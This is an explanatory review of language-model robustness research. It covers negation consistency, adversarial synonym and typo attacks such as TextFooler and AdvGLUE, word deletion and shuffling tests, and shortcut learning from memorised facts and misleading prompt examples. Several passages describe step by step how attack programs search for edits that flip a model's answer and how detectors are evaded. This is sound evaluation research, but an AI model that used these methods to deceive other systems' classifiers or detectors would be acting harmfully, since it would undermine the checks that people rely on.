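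*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested newer models on 350 groups of five questions. Each group has a simple base question and four rewrites. Most of the rewrites keep the answer the same, so the groups are not strict contrast sets. One base question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its rewrites is whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that they are.

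| Model | Base question correct (%) | All five correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 98.6 | 96.9 |

If the rewrites were as easy as the base questions, GPT-5.4-mini's 98.9% accuracy would give a consistency of about 95%. Its actual consistency is 34 points lower, while o4-mini's is slightly higher than expected from its own accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no trouble with passive rewrites, so its errors come mainly from the logic rather than unfamiliar wording.

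Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's consistency on stacked negations from 50% to 94%. Its overall score stayed the same because its consistency on questions with words like "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. With reasoning, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times on those questions and was wrong every time. Merely asking the models to think step by step changed almost nothing, as was the case with Flan-T5.

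Gu and Chen did not test people, who may also struggle with two or three negations in a row, so the drop on those questions is not clear evidence of brittleness. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses a more natural task, telling misogynistic language from text that quotes or condemns it. It reports that a leading model correctly labelled all 416 items in a contrast set of mixed Hindi and English posts.

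Simple negation can still make models fail on open-ended questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models did better within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion.

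These questions are odd, and a model might take "not" for a mistake, as some people would. But Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although knowing the capital should make it easier to name a city that isn't the capital. They examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 and other open models and traced this to how the models process "not". The word weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris", but the model still gives the original answer when its support is strong enough.

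## Typos, synonym swaps and automated attacks

Experts need time to write contrast sets. A program can add typos or swap in synonyms much faster, and these edits should not change the right answer.

Some researchers use these programs to build a fixed test set, so that every model answers the same edited questions. They often choose edits that fooled older models, which puts those models at a disadvantage, much as ANLI does with BERT and RoBERTa. Other researchers run a fresh attack on each model, in which the program tests different edits until the model's answer changes.

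### A word substitution, step by step

TextFooler, an attack program from 2020, replaces words with apparent synonyms. Gupta and colleagues used it to attack a large DeBERTa model on an MNLI question. According to the premise, people who jointly request a product cannot restrict the timing of its release. The hypothesis is "They cannot restrict timing of the release of the product", and the label is entailment.

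TextFooler removes each word in turn and measures how much the model's prediction changes. It then looks for substitutes for the most influential words that are the same part of speech and have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar lists. TextFooler tries one replacement after another until the model's answer changes.

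Here the search ended with "They cannot coerce timing of the discards of the product", and DeBERTa changed its prediction to contradiction. This counts as a successful attack by the usual definition, even though the new sentence is barely English and the premise arguably no longer entails it. Words that appear in similar contexts can differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do.

### The construction of AdvGLUE

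In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to keep only the fair edits. Their test, AdvGLUE, covers five GLUE tasks: MNLI, RTE, QQP, SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They ran TextFooler and several other programs against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. Some programs make typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", and others rearrange the grammar.

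An edit that fooled one target model also had to fool the other two, and a word-level edit could change at most 15% of the words. Five Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each remaining question, which stayed in the set if at least four of them gave it the original label.

About 90% of the edits failed somewhere in this process. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of them, for failing to fool all the targets or for changing too many words. More than half of the edits that people then saw were also unusable. The workers disagreed on 30% to 40% of these and agreed on a different label for another 20% to 30%. Boxin Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the edits were invalid or ambiguous, but their own breakdown doesn't support so high a figure.

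The test set has 4,978 questions, and about half of them contain word-level edits. It also includes questions with distracting additions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true", and questions from human-designed tests, including ANLI. These did not go through the same filters.

On the filtered questions, a single worker matched the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. This is weak evidence that people find the edits easy, because the filter required four of five workers to agree, which already guarantees about 80% agreement.

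### Large models on AdvGLUE

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE without giving them solved examples. The table compares them with three fine-tuned models from 2021 and the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard in 2023. All figures are percentages. The averages for the 2021 models weight the tasks slightly differently.

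| Model | Original questions | AdvGLUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| Best on the leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 |

The gap between scores on the original and edited questions is less than half as large for GPT-3.5 as for the best leaderboard model, but GPT-3.5 scores only 1.6 points higher on the edited questions. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3 and DeBERTa. GPT-4 has a clearer advantage, scoring 12 points higher than the leaderboard model on AdvGLUE despite scoring five points lower on the original questions.

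BERT and RoBERTa scored low partly because the attacks targeted them. However, ELECTRA was not a target and scored only 41.7%, below RoBERTa. Requiring each edit to fool several models seems to have exposed weaknesses that many models of that generation shared.

The newer models handled some kinds of edit much better than others. The next table gives accuracy in percent. For distractions, the GPT figures are simple averages over two kinds of addition.

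| Kind of question | DeBERTa-large | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 74.9 | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| TextFooler's substitutions | 65.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 |
| Distracting additions | 47.2 | 53.7 | 64.8 |
| ANLI | 22.8 | 38.9 | 63.2 |

GPT-4 had little trouble with typos, though misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" changed its answer to one NLI question from "no" to "yes". Synonym swaps remained harder and lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 87.4% to 69.9%. In one review, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" reversed its judgement. A warning in the prompt about typos and synonym swaps barely changed GPT-4's average and lowered GPT-3.5's by three points.

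*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier release of ChatGPT on AdvGLUE's small public development set (576 questions). ChatGPT's average accuracy over the five tasks was 70%, compared with 58% for text-davinci-002 and 57% for text-davinci-003, two earlier OpenAI models. Most of the other models did about as well as guessing.

Jindong Wang and colleagues report these results as attack success rates, which should count only questions that a model answered correctly before the edit. But ChatGPT's figures match its mistakes divided by the full number of questions in each task (59 of 148 for film reviews, for instance), so they are ordinary error rates. The study gives no scores on the original questions, so readers cannot tell how much of the error comes from the edits. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, have identical error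 rates on every task. That would happen if both models gave the same fixed answer to every question in a task, and their scores would then not measure the effect of typos or synonyms.

### Edits found against newer models

AdvGLUE's edits target models from 2018 and 2019. *DecodingTrust* looked for more damaging edits by running word-level attacks on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three open models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the edited questions, a set called AdvGLUE++. *DecodingTrust* did not run the attacks on the GPT models themselves, so AdvGLUE++, like AdvGLUE, is a fixed test set for them.

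| Test set | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, edits found against Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, edits found against Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, edits found against StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 |

GPT-4's gap is 9 points on AdvGLUE and 24 to 32 points on AdvGLUE++. The model may therefore have done well on AdvGLUE in large part because the edits in that set are older.

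Another possible explanation is that many of the edits changed the right answer. When judging whether two Quora questions were duplicates, GPT-4 scored 92.2% in AdvGLUE but only 23.1% with the edits found against Alpaca. Guessing would give about 50%, and confusion over odd wording should not push a model so far below that. A model that read carefully could score that low, however, if many of the right answers had changed. Replacing an important word in one of two duplicate questions can easily make them different questions.

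### Edits that change the right answer

Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens by running new attacks on their 19 fine-tuned models with TextFooler and four other programs. They sampled 100 questions from each of two tasks, MNLI and sorting news articles by topic.

Attack studies normally report this success rate:

ASR(old) = (1/|C|) × Σ 1[p(x′) ≠ g(x)]

C is the set of questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, and the sum runs over every question *x* in C. The edited version is x′, the model's answer to it is p(x′), and g(x) is the right answer to the original. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that the right answer stays the same. Gupta and colleagues added two conditions:

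ASR(revised) = (1/|C|) × Σ 1[p(x′) ≠ g(x)] × 1[g(x′) = g(x)] × 1[detect(x′) = real]

An attack now succeeds only if the right answer to the edited question, g(x′), is the same as before and a detector classifies the edited question as ordinary text. The detector was a small BERT model trained to distinguish ordinary questions from those edited by TextFooler. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI questions and 0.8% of ordinary news articles.

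TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. That comparison favours the defender, because the detector had trained on TextFooler's edits. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which alters letters rather than whole words, still fell by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI.

On MNLI, three of the five programs changed the right answer in an average of 40% of their edits. The rate was higher for a fourth, BAE, and lower for the fifth, DeepWordBug. On the news task, the rate ranged from 11% to 32%, presumably because a few odd words rarely change an article's topic.

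GPT-4 decided which answers to the edited questions were correct, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. If it was wrong at random on 20% of them, a measured rate of 40% would correspond to a true rate of roughly 30%, so the problem would remain. One of the researchers labelled samples by hand and found that 35% of TextFooler's MNLI edits were incomprehensible or too ambiguous to label.

Gupta and colleagues print ten TextFooler edits to MNLI questions, and GPT-4 gave six of them a new label. In four of those six, the new label matched the answer of the model that the edit had supposedly fooled. In one of the other two, the "coerce timing" question, GPT-4 chose neutral and DeBERTa answered contradiction. DeBERTa's answer was wrong under both the original label and GPT-4's, but the revised formula doesn't count it as a failure.

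The 6% figure measures how often an attacker would get past a system with a detector, not how brittle the model is. A model that misreads a clear sentence is brittle even if a detector would have flagged the sentence, so only the condition about the right answer matters for brittleness. If about 40% of TextFooler's edits to GPT-2-XL's questions also changed the right answer, discounting those alone would still leave a success rate of more than 50%. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the remaining edits would be too garbled for people to answer, but it could be far above 6%.

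### Fresh attacks and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, updated 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested fresh attacks on models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. In two tasks they used changes that could not affect the right answer, and in the others they checked a sample by hand, which avoided much of the validity problem. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack.

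Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the largest models resisted attacks far better than the smallest, but in spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another with a fiftieth as many parameters. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily raised the attacks' success rate.

Size helped more when the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist, much as larger models learned more from the rare MNLI examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. They also often resisted new kinds of attack better. At every size tested, an attacker who doubled their computing power gained more than a defender who did the same, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models with this training might eventually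 take more computing power to attack than to defend.

### Everyday typos

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on mild, natural changes such as common misspellings and altered capitalisation. The tasks included question answering, document search and sentiment. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The robustness score for each question was the model's worst result across the different versions of that question, so a single typo could lower it.

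The more accurate models were generally also more robust, with some large exceptions. TNLG v2 (also called MT-NLG), a base model with 530 billion parameters, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% with the changes. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate and most robust model overall. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, a tenth as many as TNLG v2, was among the top three on both measures. These two were the only large instruction-tuned models in the study, so Liang and colleagues suggest that the tuning helped. They did not run new attacks because searching for the worst edit takes many queries per question, and HELM had already used 17 million queries.

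*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) used more realistic typos, generated by a program from each language's keyboard layout. It tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, including base and instruction-tuned versions. Typos noticeably lowered the scores of both large and small models, and adding more solved examples to the prompt did not make them more robust. The study did not include commercial models such as GPT-4, which had handled most of AdvGLUE's typos two years earlier.

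## Removing words to see what a score measures

A typo or a synonym swap is meant to leave a question answerable. Some researchers instead delete words a person would need to answer it, such as all the nouns, and check whether a model still gives the official answer. If it often does, that counts against the test, because something other than the sentences' meaning must predict the labels.

### Sentences without nouns

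In 2021, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on ordinary MNLI questions and then removed one class of word at a time from the test questions. Without nouns, one premise reads "To be sure, not all are", and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a." BERT correctly labeled the pair "contradiction". Over the whole test, removing the nouns lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.7% to 69.8%, about twice what guessing would give. Accuracy held up far less well on ANLI, where RoBERTa-large fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on round 1 and came close to chance on rounds 2 and 3.

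On MNLI, removing the adverbs lowered BERT's score by 11 points and removing the nouns lowered it by 14, although the test questions contain more than four times as many nouns as adverbs. The number of deleted words therefore doesn't explain the losses. Adverbs include "not" and "never", which often signal a contradiction in MNLI.

A model that answers correctly after words are removed from a question isn't always using a shortcut. "Not all" and "every single" conflict whatever the missing noun is, so a person might also answer "contradiction". Film reviews are a clearer example. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on eight GLUE tasks, including film reviews. Removing nouns lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the reviews only from 94.6% to 87.3%, but one review still contained the words "unclassifiably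 awful", which are enough to show that it is negative. On RTE, where the model has to compare two statements, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 53.8%, close to chance.

A model might also fill in some of the missing words. On a set of paraphrases, RoBERTa correctly predicted a hidden noun 34% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 15% of the time when the other nouns were also missing.

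### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took GLUE questions that BERT and two similar models had answered correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each, which kept all the words but destroyed the grammar. On five of six tasks, the models still gave the right answer to between 76% and 89% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. On the sixth, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance, as it should, because the models classified almost every shuffled sentence as ungrammatical.

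Swapping two nouns had even less effect. It turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", and the models kept 87% of their correct answers on such Quora pairs. Half of the pairs were not duplicates, so the swap rarely changed their correct label. But even if every lost answer came from the other half, the models still labeled about three quarters of the altered pairs in that half as duplicates.

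In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each MNLI question in 100 different ways. Across the questions RoBERTa-large had answered correctly in their original form, it was right on 71% of the shuffled versions. This is more informative than the paper's finding that the model was right on at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of all questions. A model that guessed would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

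Two experts in NLI labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. The researchers had selected only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so comparing its 100% with the experts' scores exaggerates the difference between the model and people.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on text with the words in each sentence shuffled. After normal fine-tuning, this model scored 82.6% on MNLI, compared with 86.1% for one pretrained on ordinary text. MNLI therefore seems to require little knowledge of word order beyond what fine-tuning provides. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reported, however, that models trained on shuffled text still retain some information about word order.

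### Could models be repairing the damage?

Word order is often redundant. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to unscramble sentences. It succeeded 95% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", since rocks don't throw people, but only 51% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John". RoBERTa's answers to scrambled questions tended to stay the same when the original order was easy to recover, although the statistical interval for this effect narrowly includes zero.

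Larger models may be better at such repairs. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in news sentences, and GPT-4 restored the originals almost perfectly. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) found that shuffling the words in a prompt's facts barely changed large models' answers, and suggested that the models might restore the order internally. However, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models often explain a scrambled set expression correctly but fail to put it back in order.

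A model that can answer without some of the words may still use them when they are present, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI questions that a simple model could answer from surface cues and rewrote the premises to change the right answer. RoBERTa-base scored 91% on ordinary SNLI questions and about 73% on the rewritten ones, so it was using the premise in most cases. But it scored only 42% on edits that changed the right answer from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks, also tested prompting, and found that reliance on partial input varies by task and dataset.

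### How much large models keep

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion and shuffling experiments with the eight large models from their November 2026 tests on intact MNLI and ANLI. Because the models differ in accuracy on intact questions, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c)

Here s_damaged and s_intact are the scores on the damaged and intact questions, and c is the score expected from guessing. An R of 100 means the score didn't drop, and an R of 0 means it fell to chance. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. MNLI has three labels, so c is 33.3% and R is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

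The table gives R in percent, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
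| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | – | – |

When nouns are removed, the systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models are within two points of each other on MNLI and five on ANLI, so the larger one does about as well as the smaller one on MNLI without the nouns.

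Most of these figures include the correction for a model's preference for one label. When nouns were removed from the MNLI questions, DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of them, and the correction raises its R from 22% to 49%. Mistral and Grok returned no scores for the individual labels, so their figures are uncorrected and probably too low.

Grok is the only model that keeps almost as much of its score on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning before answering could be the cause, but Grok is the only reasoning model in the study. It also answered only 400 questions per task, so its R on MNLI could easily be off by ten points.

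Some of the contrast between the two tests comes from their subject matter. ANLI items more often involve names and dates, and when only the numbers were removed, the four open-weight models kept 96% to 98% of their performance on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI. For some models, the contrast disappeared when the whole premise was removed. GPT-4o then kept 26% of its performance on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, where either the hypotheses contained cues to the answer or GPT-4o had learned some of the facts they state in training.

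### Memorised questions or shortcuts?

MNLI has been public since 2017, so a model might recognise a question from the words that remain. If so, removing words should reduce its accuracy less on questions that were in its training data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found only 21% of MNLI's premises in OLMo 2's training text, compared with 72% for round 1 of ANLI, although models keep much more of their performance on MNLI. Few of MNLI's longer hypotheses appeared in the training text.

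They then compared the losses on questions whose premise they had found with the losses on the rest, across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, not many more than the four expected by chance, and the seven differences went in both directions. The search would miss reworded copies, and the training data of the models other than OLMo are unknown. *Lost in Inference* also checked for overlap and found no inflated scores on MNLI or SNLI, although overlap with the training text was common for both.

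The evidence for shortcuts is stronger. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI as Gururangan and colleagues had, into questions that a simple classifier could answer from the hypothesis alone and questions that it got wrong. If models use the same cues, altering the text should reduce their accuracy less on the first group, as long as the cues remain. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the first group than on the second when nouns were removed, 10 points less when words were shuffled and 18 points less when the premise was removed.

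The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained. OLMo 3 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen then lost two to four points more on the questions the classifier had got right. Many of MNLI's cues are short function words such as "no", which remain when the nouns are removed but not when only nouns and verbs are kept. In the example above, keeping only nouns and verbs would remove both "not all" and "every single", leaving no reason to answer "contradiction".

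Negation is only part of the explanation, because this kind of damage also removes adjectives. Restoring the adverbs, including "not", raised Qwen's R on MNLI from 34% to 54%, but restoring the adjectives instead raised it to 52%. The hosted models also didn't show the pattern consistently on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost nine points more, not less, on the questions with cues.

Models can also use what they already know to make up for missing words. In a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, the wording of the questions gives almost no clue to the answers. Five models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages that contain the evidence, probably because they already knew many of the answers.

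### New questions with and without the cues

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses for most of them, in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled each pair without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept a pair only if every label matched that answer and nobody reported a problem. The final set had 168 questions in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues and 52 pairs taken from different versions of the same article.

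The table gives the score on intact questions and R for two kinds of damage, all in percent. The first figure in each cell is for MNLI-style questions and the second is for those without the cues.

| Model | Intact | R, no nouns | R, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
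| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | – |

When nouns are removed, every model keeps more of its score on the MNLI-style questions than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remain, every model tested keeps more on the other questions. No model can have memorised these questions, so memorisation can't explain the pattern. Grok shows it too, so reasoning doesn't seem to prevent a model from using the cues when the nouns are gone. Some differences are small, such as DeepSeek's four-point difference without nouns. The models also answered the same few questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

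Besides lacking the known cues, the hypotheses in one style are longer than those in the other, and they may contain other cues that nobody looked for. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) showed that SNLI-style hypotheses written by language models contain cues too. GPT-4, for example, used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. BERT could label 86% to 96% of the model-written hypotheses without the premise, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. Checking the hypotheses alone can also miss cues that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this by planting a code word in each sentence.

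The scores on the intact questions suggest that models don't need the known cues. All eight models score between 93% and 98% when those cues are absent, even though they keep much of their MNLI score when the nouns are removed. Shortcuts raise MNLI scores at any model size, but a model that does well on MNLI may still be able to draw the inference properly.

The exact scores on the new questions are less certain. Most questions had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Each task had only one prompt template, and another wording could have changed the scores. Still, OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model of known size, scored 94.6% on the questions without the cues, within four points of the 32-billion-parameter version's score.

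## Shortcuts that appear in large models

The cues in SNLI and MNLI come from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Large models can also take shortcuts that have little to do with a test's writers, using facts learned in pretraining or patterns in a prompt's examples.

### Remembered facts

A model that has memorized a hypothesis as a fact may label it "entailment" whatever the premise is. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested for this with short sentences about two named things. In one pair, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, which changed this premise to "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true but no longer follows, since most residents of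 Texas are not politicians. A model that still answers "entailment" is probably relying on memorized facts about Bush.

McKenna and colleagues also asked each model whether each hypothesis was true on its own. With the random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labeled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and 2.0 for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. About 10% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, but this probably explains little of the difference. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

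The next table divides the original questions by whether relying on memory would lead a model to the right answer. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. For the last two columns, McKenna and colleagues replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", which makes facts harder to recognise.

| Model | Memory right | Memory wrong | Memory right, no names | Memory wrong, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
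| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 do little better than guessing when what they memorized suggests the wrong answer. In a smaller check, GPT-4's lead over guessing also fell from 14.8 points to 5.6. LLaMA and PaLM are base models, so the shortcut comes from pretraining, not instruction tuning. The study tested only one size from each family, so it can't show whether size makes the problem better or worse.

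Word frequency is another shortcut. Specific verbs, such as "sprint", are usually rarer than the general verbs they entail, such as "run", so a rarer verb in the premise is a fair sign of entailment. With random premises and no names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the premise had the rarer verb phrase.

McKenna and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier fine-tuned models that labelled hypotheses without a premise also relied on remembered facts. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this reliance comes from pretraining, while the older hypothesis cues come from the datasets. Better NLI training data would therefore not remove the reliance on remembered facts.

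### Invented facts and hypothetical statements

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separated comprehension from memory by using invented things that no model could know about. For example, "Zorg is a stew" is neither true nor false because Zorg does not exist, whereas "Bigos is a stew" is true and "Bigos is a cake" is false. The models read one sentence and answered a question about it. LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts) followed plain statements almost perfectly, even those that contradicted known facts.

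Hypothetical statements were much harder. One text stated that the Zogloxians, an invented people, would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The correct response to a question about what the Zogloxians fought for is that the text doesn't answer it, but GPT-3.5 answered "women's rights". The model can't have remembered this from its training data, since the Zogloxians don't exist.

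Memory made models more likely to overlook an "if" or a "might" when the rest of the sentence matched a known fact. They also sometimes ignored the text altogether, answering "Euro" after reading that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now. Telling models to use only the text raised accuracy, but the pattern remained. Each set had only 50 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

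Remembered answers still interfere in models of 2026, as Yoon and colleagues found with their negated questions.

### Misleading examples in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a shortcut in the four labelled texts, such as film reviews, that each prompt gave as examples. Every example with one of the labels ended in the same irrelevant word or in the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added that ending to test texts with the opposite label, which a model would get wrong if it had learned to associate the ending with the first label.

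The table averages their results for OPT models over four datasets, three of reviews and one of offensive posts.

| OPT size | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Drop with the word (points) | Drop with the sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. The misleading word lowers accuracy most at 13 billion parameters, but the drop from the misleading sentence barely changes with size. The largest model started from a higher score, so it was still right 57% of the time with the sentence, compared with 55% for the smallest. Of the two sizes of GPT-2 they compared, the larger lost 34 points on average with the word and the smaller lost only one,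 but the smaller was already scoring near chance without it.

A second task gave the opposite result. Models had to copy a director's name or a departure date out of a sentence. In the examples, marks surrounded the right answer, but in the test sentences they surrounded something else. The 13-billion-parameter OPT lost less accuracy than the 1.3-billion-parameter one on both datasets, whether the marks were letters or words. With word marks, accuracy on directors' names fell by 6.6 points for the larger model and 15.6 points for the smaller one.

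In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with examples from HANS, a test in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Each prompt had eight HANS examples of one grammatical kind, all with the same label, and eight SNLI examples with the other label. The test questions were all of that grammatical kind, but the premise entailed the hypothesis in only half of them. A model misled by the examples would give the same answer to every question.

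On four of the six kinds, GPT-4 was at least 95% accurate without examples, and the misleading examples did not hurt its performance. The gap between its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed questions stayed within about a point, while GPT-3.5's gap was as large as 23 points. The other two kinds were harder. In one, the answer depends on a verb. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but the same sentence with "believed" does not. In the other, the answer depends on an adverb such as "clearly" or "hopefully". The table gives the difference in accuracy, in points, between entailed and non-entailed questions.

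| Kind | Model | No examples | HANS examples all entailed | HANS examples all non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | GPT-3.5 | 81 | 86 | 30 |
| Verb | GPT-4 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | GPT-3.5 | 85 | 92 | 39 |
| Adverb | GPT-4 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

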